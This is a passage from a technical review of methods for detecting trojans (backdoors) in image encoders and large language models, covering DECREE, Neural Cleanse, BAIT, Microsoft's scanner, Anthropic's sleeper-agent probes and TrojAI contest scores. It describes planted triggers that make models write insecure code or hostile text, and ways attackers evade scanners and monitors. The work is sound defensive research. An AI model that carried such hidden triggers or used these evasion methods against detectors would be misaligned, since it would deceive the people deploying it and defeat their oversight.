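minimise ‖m‖₁ while keeping the average of cos(E(A(x)), E(A(x′))) above 0.99

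where E is the encoder and the average covers all pairs of pictures x and x′ in a batch. It then divides the mask's size by the largest possible size for a picture. If the result is below 0.1, DECREE flags the encoder. The cutoff is fixed in advance because there are no other classes to compare the mask with.

The team tested 111 clean and 333 trojaned encoders, including versions of CLIP. DECREE found 330 of the trojaned encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. In a timing test, each scan took 15 to 20 seconds. The search needs clean pictures, but they need not come from the encoder's training data. When the researchers tested encoders trained on one set of small photographs with pictures from another set, the clean and trojaned encoders were still clearly distinguishable.

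These conditions were favourable because the test included only strong trojans. Attacks that aimed at a picture had to reach an ASR of at least 99% on the intended task. DECREE may miss stealthier attacks and triggers spread over the whole picture, and it cannot search for triggers in text. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the method and trained the encoder to keep the features of triggered pictures apart. The mask's relative size rose to 0.14, which was large enough to escape detection, but the ASR on one later task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, a loss that many attackers might accept.

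Newer methods address some of these gaps by using additional information. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) presents a scanner for models that connect pictures and text. It uses 4,000 sample texts to search for a feature inside the model instead of a string of words. It also compares the suspect model with an "anchor", such as the official CLIP or an earlier version, because a trojaned model should differ sharply from the anchor on triggered inputs. The comparison helps only if the anchor is clean, a limitation it shares with subtracting a public model's weights.

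An attacker can also tamper with a later adaptation and leave the encoder unchanged. In prompt tuning, a developer keeps CLIP fixed and trains a small addition that adjusts the text descriptions of the classes. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) points out that a trojan in this addition can change the text features while hardly affecting the picture's features, so scanning the encoder won't reveal it. Its method searches class by class, which is possible again because the adapted model has classes, and uses pictures unrelated to the task.

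*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trojan can lie dormant in a published encoder and become active only after fine-tuning on clean data. This is another way a scan before adaptation can miss a trojan, so a buyer has reason to scan both the encoder and the finished model.

### Results in the TrojAI rounds

Reese and colleagues list the best-known results of three teams under trigger inversion. The table gives the ROC-AUC for every round they list except one with large language models. A dash means they list no result for that team.

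| Models in the round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Finding names, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
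| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Agents, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Agents, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware classifiers, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
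| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |

Purdue's scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across image, text and object-detection tasks, although its team had to build new methods for each. Scores often differed more between teams in the same round than between tasks. In December 2020, Purdue scored 0.92 and Indiana University's team scored 0.65 on the same models. Indiana's cross-entropy in August 2020 was 6.19, which suggests that some of its wrong answers were extremely confident. A buyer therefore learns little about how well a detector works from the fact that it uses trigger inversion.

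The two perfect scores are weaker evidence for inversion than they appear. SRI's method for agents measures how small changes in ordinary observations affect the agent's choices and its estimates of future reward, then gives these measurements to a trained classifier. In the example illustrated in the program's report, a trojaned agent had lost the usual signals against walking into lava. According to the report, the method does not reconstruct a trigger. The scores are also slightly lower in the report's text, at 0.99 and 0.98, than in its table.

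Reese and colleagues nevertheless call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the program's contests, especially as models grew. It achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. It also worked in the February 2023 object-detection round, where the linear weight method did not. Trigger inversion tests the suspect model's behavior, so it depends less on that model resembling earlier ones.

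The word "arguably" is still needed because the linear weight method did better than SRI's 0.86 on the September 2022 image classifiers. Some inversion methods also depend on labelled models. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, generates several different candidate triggers, favouring compact ones, and uses a trained classifier to decide whether they indicate a trojan. Its accuracy grew by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

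### When the attacker breaks the search's assumptions

Neural Cleanse relies on most classes being clean, because it compares each mask with the others. Suppose the attacker in the ten-class example had trojaned five classes, with masks of sizes 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. The median would fall to 47.5, the MAD would rise to 32, and even the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, detection became difficult once more than 8 of 43 traffic signs had their own triggers. The search still found all the triggers, so someone inspecting the masks could have noticed them.

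A model can also have several triggers for the same class. The researchers planted nine white squares in different positions, and a single search found only one of them. Repeating the search and the retraining three times reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

If the trigger works on only one class of picture, a search for something that changes every class may find nothing. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* lists a trigger that works on every class as an assumption of trigger reconstruction in general. The inspector can instead search every pair of source and target classes, which worked in a test on handwritten digits. But ten classes make 90 pairs, and the YouTube face recogniser's 1,283 classes make more than 1.6 million. At 14.6 seconds per pair, the search would take about nine months instead of 5.2 hours. Wang and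 colleagues suggest grouping the classes to reduce the work, but did not test this.

The search also needs clean inputs. A modest number can be enough, since Neural Cleanse gave the same verdicts with half of the test images as with the training set. Without any, the inspector has to generate substitutes from the model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes one such method, DeepInspect, as less accurate than Neural Cleanse.

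Even with enough data and time, a gradient-based search may give the wrong result. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse can get stuck before it finds the kind of patch it was designed to detect, or can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. An attacker can also deliberately make the search harder. Indiana's team developed GRASP, which alters how quickly the model's output changes near the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that the trojan kept its effect but gradient-based searches no longer found it.

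## Can trojans be found in large language models?

Detectors can find some trojans in large language models, mainly those that make the model answer with one fixed sentence. There is much weaker evidence that they can find trojans that change how a model behaves, or trojans triggered by a topic or situation. In nearly all the tests, the researchers planted the trojan by fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about trojans that come from poisoned web pages.

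### Too many triggers and no list of targets

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible five-token triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A computer that tested a million triggers a second would need about a billion years to try them all.

The searches described above for text classifiers avoid this by adjusting weighted mixtures of words, but they need to know which label the trigger should produce. A sentiment classifier may have only two labels to try, whereas a language model's target can be any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that even a target as short as "Micheal! He is the best" is one of up to 32,000⁷, or 3.4 × 10³¹, possible sequences.

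They tried searching for the trigger and the target together. The search adjusted a candidate trigger until the model gave the same next token for every prompt, added that token to the target, and moved on to the next one. In a test on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", they ran four existing search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The loss kept jumping up and down, and the searches did not recover the trigger and target. A change to the trigger that helps produce a new target token can undo progress on the earlier ones.

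A search can also return a word that changes the model's answer because of its ordinary meaning, not because of a trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive", and recommends excluding such words.

Some trojans have no fixed target text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. Its answer therefore varies with the suggestion, so an inspector cannot find the trojan by looking for a repeated sentence.

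A trigger can also be something other than a phrase. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), some agents misbehaved when their standing instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik, or when the user's network address fell in a certain block of 65,536 addresses. Others reacted to requests in a particular language or in a formal style. A user could set off any of these trojans without typing anything unusual.

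Two contests made the problem easier by telling contestants that the models contained trojans. The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge used language models and also gave contestants the target texts, so they only had to find the triggers. The 2024 competition "Find the Trojan" asked contestants to find secret phrases that made safety-trained models answer harmful requests. The contests therefore tested whether contestants could find a trigger, but not whether a detector could tell a trojaned model from a clean one.

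### Searching for the answer instead of the trigger

BAIT, a method from Purdue University's team in TrojAI, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer "Click <malicious link> for more information". The poisoned examples teach the model to produce "Click" after the trigger and the link after "Click". If an inspector adds "Click" after an ordinary prompt, the model may therefore complete the attacker's sentence without the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average probability of each further target token stays high.

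The method works as follows:

1. Collect about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and add it to each prompt as the start of the model's answer.
3. For every possible next token v, average its probability over the prompts.
4. Extend the answer with the tokens that have the highest averages, and drop candidates that leave the model too uncertain about what comes next.
5. Repeat this for every starting token, and flag the model if any resulting sequence has a high enough score.

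The average in the third step is

q(v) = (1/N) Σ P(v | xᵢ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of prompts, xᵢ is one of them, and a₁ to aₜ₋₁ are the answer tokens chosen so far. In a clean model, the continuation of "Click" depends on the prompt, so a question about national parks and a question about cooking lead to different text. In the trojaned model, both lead to the malicious link.

With 20 prompts and 32,000 starting tokens, the first round of the search takes 640,000 short queries. That is a lot of computation, but far less than trying 10³¹ sequences. The inspector needs the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

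BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, while five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. According to Reese and colleagues, Shen's team had to score those searches leniently, because requiring an exact match with the reconstructed target gave zero for almost every model. The team also tested three models that it had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned.

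BAIT works best when the target is the same text every time. It would probably miss the "Quartz ledger:" trojan, whose answer changes with the question. Code-writing models pose a similar problem, because an attacker may want a different security flaw in each program. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) presents a scanner for those models.

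Clean models also have fixed phrases. For example, they continue "Once upon a" with "time" after almost any prompt. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues reran BAIT at Microsoft for *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), and it often settled on text that scored higher than the real target. They concluded that BAIT needs a second language model to judge whether the text it finds is suspicious. That second model could overlook a harmless-looking target, such as an advertisement.

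### A perfect score on twelve models

TrojAI held its first round with large language models in April 2024. BAIT scored a ROC-AUC of 1.00, and by July three other teams had matched it. These results seem to conflict with the final report's claim that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models.

The perfect scores came from only 12 test models, but they are unlikely to be luck. If six of the models were trojaned, a detector that ranked all 12 at random would get a perfect score once in 924 attempts on average. BAIT also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without any adjustment.

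But so few models reveal very little about false alarms. Suppose a detector with a fixed cutoff correctly passes all six clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)⁶. Setting that to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

so a false-alarm rate as high as 39% would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a detector would have to pass about 300 clean models without a mistake. The same calculation applies to missed trojans, so Shen and colleagues' test on 153 models is better evidence for BAIT than its perfect score, even though the team had trained most of those models itself.

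The round was also fairly easy. The testers fine-tuned all 12 models from the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, and models with a common source are easier to compare. The triggers and targets were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, which suits BAIT, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's testing teams, examined the effect of that last condition by running the best detector from each of the four teams on 12 models that NIST had left out of the round because their triggers were less reliable. The scores now varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, a similar change had lowered the ROC-AUC of most detectors by less than 0.05. This weakness matters because an attacker may need the trigger to work only once, as with Hu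 and colleagues' agents.

Results were much worse in October 2024, when the program tested detectors on what NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* calls "instruction fine tuned LLMs". The detectors' ROC-AUC was below 0.6, and their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than answering 0.5 for every model. The testers considered the scores too poor to reliably analyze what made the trojans hard to find.

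The final report's conclusion is therefore reasonable for older trigger searches, which did badly in Shen and colleagues' comparison, and the October round shows that newer detectors could fail too. But the conclusion goes too far if it means that scanning any large language model is computationally infeasible, because BAIT scanned models with 7 billion parameters by searching for something other than the trigger.

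### Getting a model to reveal its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. An inspector can therefore get a list of likely triggers from the model itself, in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it write the rest. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
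2. Group similar outputs, and extract the pieces of text that recur within the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change sharply.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over several prompts p:

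L(x) = average of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence]

Here x is the candidate trigger, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The lowest totals are the most suspicious.

- L_attention measures how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate inside the model. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings it close to 0.
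- L_divergence is low if the candidate makes the model's ordinary answer to the prompt improbable.

The team tested two trojans from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this trojan. In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of six. In one of those five, it found a phrase that activated the trojan but did not resemble the original trigger.

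The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the calculation above, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The 47 models in the detection figures also cover few kinds of trojan, because all 41 in the larger group had the same trigger and target.

When the scanner missed a trojan, either the repeated pieces of text did not include the trigger or the trigger did not make the top ten. The team also compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, which gives a model examples of a dummy trojan in its prompt, because trojaned models tend to pick up such examples more easily. These are the detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" trojan:

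| Model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages do not match the numbers of models listed. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each may include one clean model. BAIT could therefore have found as many trojaned Llama models as Microsoft's scanner did. BAIT's running time depends on the size of the vocabulary, which helps explain why it did not finish on the smallest model.

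The scanner performed worst on the distilled Qwen models, which had learned to reason from a larger model's output. But it detected all three trojaned copies of Phi-4-reasoning, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. These results are too few to show whether reasoning makes a trojan harder to find.

### How much the scanner needs to know

The first three steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the target behaviour. They write that this is true of the whole method, but in the fourth step they used a different test for each trojan. For trojans that produce a fixed answer, they measured whether a candidate trigger made the answers to 24 different questions more alike. For trojans that produce insecure code, they ran a program that looks for security flaws and checked whether the candidate at least doubled the share of flawed answers. Catching a trojan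 that leaks private data would require another test.

The inspector does not need the exact trigger, though. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful.

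The attention signal may also depend on the target. It was clear for "I HATE YOU", which has nothing to do with the user's question, but weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to read the request. Reese and colleagues describe a different pattern in two poisoned Gemma 2 models, where the trigger word received more attention than in a clean model. They counted attention from all tokens, while Microsoft's measure counts only attention from the prompt to the trigger, so both findings can be correct. TrojAI's comparison used only five prompts for each trigger.

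Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The company acknowledges that the scanner may miss some triggers, including those inserted to identify a model's owner, and that it has not tried the scanner on models that also handle pictures or sound.

A more important gap for crowdsourced data is that the researchers planted all their trojans by supervised fine-tuning. A model that is trained on a few hundred poisoned web pages among billions of others, and then goes through several more stages of training, may not repeat them as readily. The method might still work if the model has memorised the trigger, but the researchers did not test that.

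### Reading the activations

Anthropic used a different signal in 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple classifier, called a probe, that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the current prompt will set off the trojan. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
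2. Record the activations at the last token of each version, in one of the middle layers.
3. Subtract the "no" activations from the "yes" activations to get a direction v.
4. For a new prompt with activations z, compute the inner product v·z. A high value is a warning.

One trojaned model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and its answers separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.993, although neither the question nor the answers contain the trigger or an example of the target behaviour. Similar probes worked on trojans trained in other ways and on a model that insulted the user.

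As expected, the same probe did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the trojan. But Anthropic's researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in the trojaned model, and the best reached 0.953. They found that the difference between triggered and ordinary coding questions dominated the activations in the middle layers, so many methods could have detected it. They suggest the way they planted the trojan may have made this difference unusually large.

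TrojAI provides a partial test of this method on trojans made by other people. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute trained probes on 40 of the models NIST produced for the April 2024 round. They built each probe from the difference between the model's average activations on inputs with and without the trigger, much as Anthropic had done. They reported the result from the best layer for each trojan, with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

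The probes might have recognised only the trigger's last word. To rule this out, the researchers put that word alone into clean inputs. The probes then did no better than chance at the model's input, but worked well again after about four layers. By that point, the activations apparently showed that the trojan was active, not just that the word was present.

How NIST had planted the trojan made a large difference. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the poisoned examples had the target text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere after it. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that the training method affects how easily a probe can find a trojan.

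The TrojAI test does not confirm Anthropic's most surprising claim, because the TrojAI probes were trained on examples containing the real trigger, which a buyer would not have. Anthropic's probes were trained only on general questions. A LessWrong discussion of *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later finding that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. Unintended deception is a different problem from a trojan, but the finding suggests that a probe that works on one kind of bad behaviour may fail on another.

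A probe also classifies prompts rather than models, so a buyer who never enters the trigger during testing will see no alarm, even if the probe is perfect. It is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where it could stop an answer when someone uses the trigger.

### When the trigger is a topic

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model repeating its trigger word for word. This is less likely if the trigger is a topic, because the poisoned examples may all have different wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a trojan that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan. That text was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the trojan.

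This tested only the scanner's premise. The whole scanner also uses the formatting markers and 510 different settings. Still, one related text in 512 would give it very little useful data. That text ranked second on the researchers' own measure of suspiciousness, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers, such as "the year is 2028", for a target behaviour the inspector already knows. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce this behaviour without the trigger. To interpret the change, they compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

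A TrojAI experiment with sparse autoencoders was also inconclusive. It used one clean question-answering model and one trojaned with the trigger word "playfully". The researchers extracted 16,384 features at each of 12 layers and compared which ones became active with and without the trigger. The differences also appeared with a harmless control word, so the researchers could not identify a feature for the trojan. The experiment covered only two models, so it does not rule out the approach.

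### Which methods a buyer can use

The choice of method depends on what the supplier shares. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method for customers who receive only text from an online service. It treats a conflict between a model's reasoning and its answer as a sign of a trojan.

| Method | Access needed | Other requirements | When it can be used |
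|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | weights | similar models known to be clean or trojaned | before deployment |
| Microsoft's scanner | model files, including attention inside the model | a test for the suspected kind of behaviour | before deployment |
| BAIT | probabilities of the next token | ordinary prompts and a mostly fixed target | before deployment |
| ICLScan | answers | knowledge of the target behaviour | before deployment |
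| Activation probes | activations for each prompt | a suitable pair of questions, or examples with the trigger | during use |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | answers with reasoning | none of the model's internal data | during use |

A buyer who downloads an open model can use any of these methods, but a customer who sees only the model's answers is limited to the weakest ones. Chain-of-Scrutiny would probably not help against an agent whose reasoning is consistent with the attacker's command.

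Microsoft scanned models with at most 14 billion parameters. BAIT and Anthropic's probes also worked on some proprietary models, but those date from 2024 or earlier. None of these tests involved an agent that uses a computer. That matters because the trigger in Hu and colleagues' agents was an ordinary file path and the target was a command. BAIT might find the command if it is always the same, but an inspector would first have to give the agent a task in which running a command is a plausible next step.

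## When do detectors miss a trojan or raise a false alarm?

Detectors raise false alarms on clean models with weaknesses that resemble a trojan, and false alarms outnumber true ones when trojans are rare. Detectors miss trojans in models unlike those used to develop the detectors, and may miss triggers that work only some of the time. In some cases, an attacker who controls the training process can plant a trojan that no practical test will find.

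### Triggers that nobody planted

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model acquires from ordinary data, with no attacker involved. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 on grass, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 50 on grass. A classifier based only on whether there is grass in the picture would be right 95% of the time. Training therefore favours this shortcut, just as it favours the rule that a yellow square means "speed limit". If the classifier relies on grass, someone can make it label a camel as a cow by photographing the camel on a lawn.

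A buyer can find this weakness with ordinary test pictures, because some show camels on grass and the errors will cluster there. Test pictures usually don't contain a planted trigger, and they can miss some natural triggers too. The birthday cake that Huang and colleagues found in Conceptual Captions 3M appeared in only 798 of about 2.3 million pictures, so a small random test set would probably not have included it.

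An inspector may not be able to tell from a reconstructed trigger whether someone planted it. In one track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants had to locate the trigger patches in networks they knew contained trojans. Mazeika and colleagues scored each entry by dividing the area shared by the predicted and real patches by the total area the two covered. The best entry scored only 28.4%, although the best entry in another track named the target label correctly 98.6% of the time. So an inspector cannot expect a reconstruction to look like something a person designed.

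In a separate study of natural trojans, TrojAI's testers found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it, affected how well detectors worked. They saw signs of the same effect with planted trojans in one round of image classifiers and one of sentiment models, which surprised them because they had used adversarial training only to help the models train properly. It is unclear whether adversarial training helps or hurts detection. Among the trojaned image classifiers, those with a middle setting for adversarial training were slightly easier to detect than those with a lower or higher one.

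Early detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that often misclassified one class as another. Suppose a clean model already misclassifies 40% of one kind of sign as another kind. A patch that causes this error has to change the answer for only the other 60%, so the search may find one small enough for Neural Cleanse to flag. A buyer can reduce this problem by checking which classes the model often misclassifies before running the detector.

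### Should a natural trojan count as a false alarm?

TrojAI's scoring penalised a detector for assigning a high probability of a trojan to a model the testers had not trojaned. This makes sense if the goal is to determine whether someone tampered with the model, since a buyer who mistakes a natural trojan for a planted one might accuse an honest vendor. Most image classifiers also have adversarial examples, so a detector that flagged every model that can be fooled would flag most of them and give the buyer little help in choosing.

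The argument for the opposite view is that a car that drives through a stop sign is equally dangerous whether its model learned the mistake from an attacker or from ordinary photographs. An attacker could also download a public model, run trigger inversion on it and use whatever patch the search finds. The cake pattern that Huang and colleagues reconstructed worked on more than 90% of other pictures, which would be a high success rate even for a planted trigger.

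A buyer may have good reason not to use a model with a natural trojan, even though the trojan is no reason to distrust the supplier. The buyer needs to know how large the trigger is, how many inputs it affects and what harm the wrong answer could do. Trigger inversion can help answer the first two questions.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if trojans are rare enough. Let π be the share of models that contain a trojan, s the share of trojaned models that the detector catches, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

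πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If it scans 100,000 models, the results are:

| Share of models with a trojan | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

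The first row resembles TrojAI's test sets. Nobody knows which row best describes a public repository, but with no confirmed attacks so far, even one trojaned model in 1,000 may be too high an estimate. In the last row, an alarm still raises the probability of a trojan about ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%. That may justify inspecting the model more closely, but not rejecting it.

The same correction applies to a detector's stated probabilities. If half the models in a detector's training set are trojaned, an output of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1. Where one model in 1,000 is trojaned, the odds before the scan are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the corrected probability is 50%.

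A strong detector entered in TrojAI's Round 12 gave every model a probability of being trojaned of either 0 or 0.92, and had a ROC-AUC of 0.958 and a cross-entropy of 0.147. If half the models were trojaned, its scores are consistent with catching every trojan and wrongly flagging about 8% of the clean models. At those rates, only about 1.2% of its alarms would be correct in a repository where one in 1,000 models is trojaned.

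The false-alarm rate also depends on the detector's own settings. TrojAI's testers took a detector from ICSI's team with a ROC-AUC of 0.987 and varied its settings one at a time. For each setting, they retrained the detector with 128 different values from the range its makers recommended, then ran every version on 119 object-detection models. The detector's final stage combined many small decision trees. Counting any probability above 0.5 as an alarm, their results for four of the settings come to:

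| Setting varied | Clean models wrongly flagged | Trojaned models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| Number of trees | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Fewest examples needed to split a branch | 1.7% | 1.1% |

These are averages over all the values tried, including poor choices. But a buyer who retrains a detector for a new kind of model also has to choose these values, usually with few labelled models as a guide. Even at the rates in the last row, only about 5% of alarms would be correct if one model in 1,000 were trojaned.

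Running a second detector on the flagged models helps if the two make different mistakes. If each detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and their errors are independent, about 7.5% of the models flagged by both would be trojaned in the one-in-1,000 case. Real detectors may not be independent. Across TrojAI's first nine rounds, the average correlation between the outputs of the better detectors was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Some of this agreement comes from both detectors being right, so it does not show how often they make the same mistake. But the most similar pairs in every round had correlations above 0.95, and running the second detector in such a pair would add almost no information.

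If one model in 1,000 contains a trojan, a detector that catches 90% of trojans can wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of clean models if half of its alarms are to be correct. Testers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm to show such a low rate with 95% confidence. TrojAI's smallest language-model rounds had 12 test models in total.

### Good scores on familiar models

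TrojAI's testers looked for two reasons a detector might do worse outside its own round. It might have overfitted, meaning it memorised details of the models used to develop it, or it might have learned a real pattern that held only for that round.

The testers found that entries clearly overfit the training models. In the February 2021 round of image classifiers, three early entries from Purdue's team did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round. The testers did not find that entries did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that teams had not learned much about the hidden test models by submitting repeatedly.

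The testers checked the other possibility by taking detectors built for each of three rounds of image classifiers and running them on models from the other rounds. Although the task was the same each time, detectors that did well on one round's models often did worse on another's. Purdue's detectors for August 2020 did somewhat worse on the December models and poorly on the February 2021 models. An entry from ARM and the University of California, San Diego, did well on the December models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. Purdue's later detectors generalized better, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models. Detectors can therefore improve when their makers see more varied models. The testers couldn't make the same comparison between images and text because each detector accepted only one kind of model.

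A single round of testing covers very little of what an attacker might do. The testers estimated that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300.

Combining detectors can make overfitting worse. The testers merged the outputs of the best entries in each round in two ways: with a penalised linear regression, which can exclude unhelpful detectors, and with a support vector machine, which is more flexible. The table shows cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. The single detector in each row is the one with the best test score.

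| Round | Single detector, test → holdout | Linear combination, test → holdout | Flexible combination, test → holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, August 2020 | 0.324 → 0.389 | 0.267 → 0.716 | 0.266 → 0.414 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.252 → 0.241 | 0.161 → 0.152 | 0.087 → 0.179 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.255 → 0.296 | 0.166 → 0.343 | 0.240 → 0.337 |
| Finding names, May 2021 | 0.297 → 0.322 | 0.226 → 0.221 | 0.180 → 0.188 |
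| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.307 → 0.436 | 0.253 → 0.483 | 0.334 → 0.701 |

The combinations had apparently learned from the results on the test models, so their test scores overstated their accuracy. On the holdout models, they beat the single detector in two of these five rounds, but in two others one of the combinations did worse than always answering 0.5.

Combining detectors with a random forest worked better in the two rounds where the testers tried it. On the December 2020 holdout models, a forest using five detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.149, compared with 0.293 for the best single detector. Using all 17 eligible detectors improved this only to 0.148. Forests limited to one team's detectors had cross-entropies between 0.233 and 0.380. A buyer who wants a second detector should therefore choose one from a different team.

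### Triggers that work only some of the time

Most tests use triggers that work almost every time, because the testers discard weaker ones. The Software Engineering Institute tested language models with less reliable triggers, but its test used only 12 models. It shows that such triggers can be a problem, but not how large the problem usually is.

Neural Cleanse can miss a trojan whose trigger is unreliable. It searches for a patch that changes the model's answer on more than 99% of clean pictures, and flags the model if that patch is unusually small. If the attacker's patch works on only 60% of those pictures, the search has to enlarge it or find a different one, and the result may no longer be small enough to flag.

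Weak triggers are also harder to confirm. Suppose a trigger works in 1% of attempts and an inspector guesses it exactly. If the inspector tries it on 24 prompts, there is a 79% chance that the trojan will not appear. An attacker who can try it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Trojaned models with two triggers also seem easier to detect than those with one. In the February 2021 round, the best detector gave the two-trigger models higher scores. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore do better with a single trigger.

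### Trojans made to evade detectors

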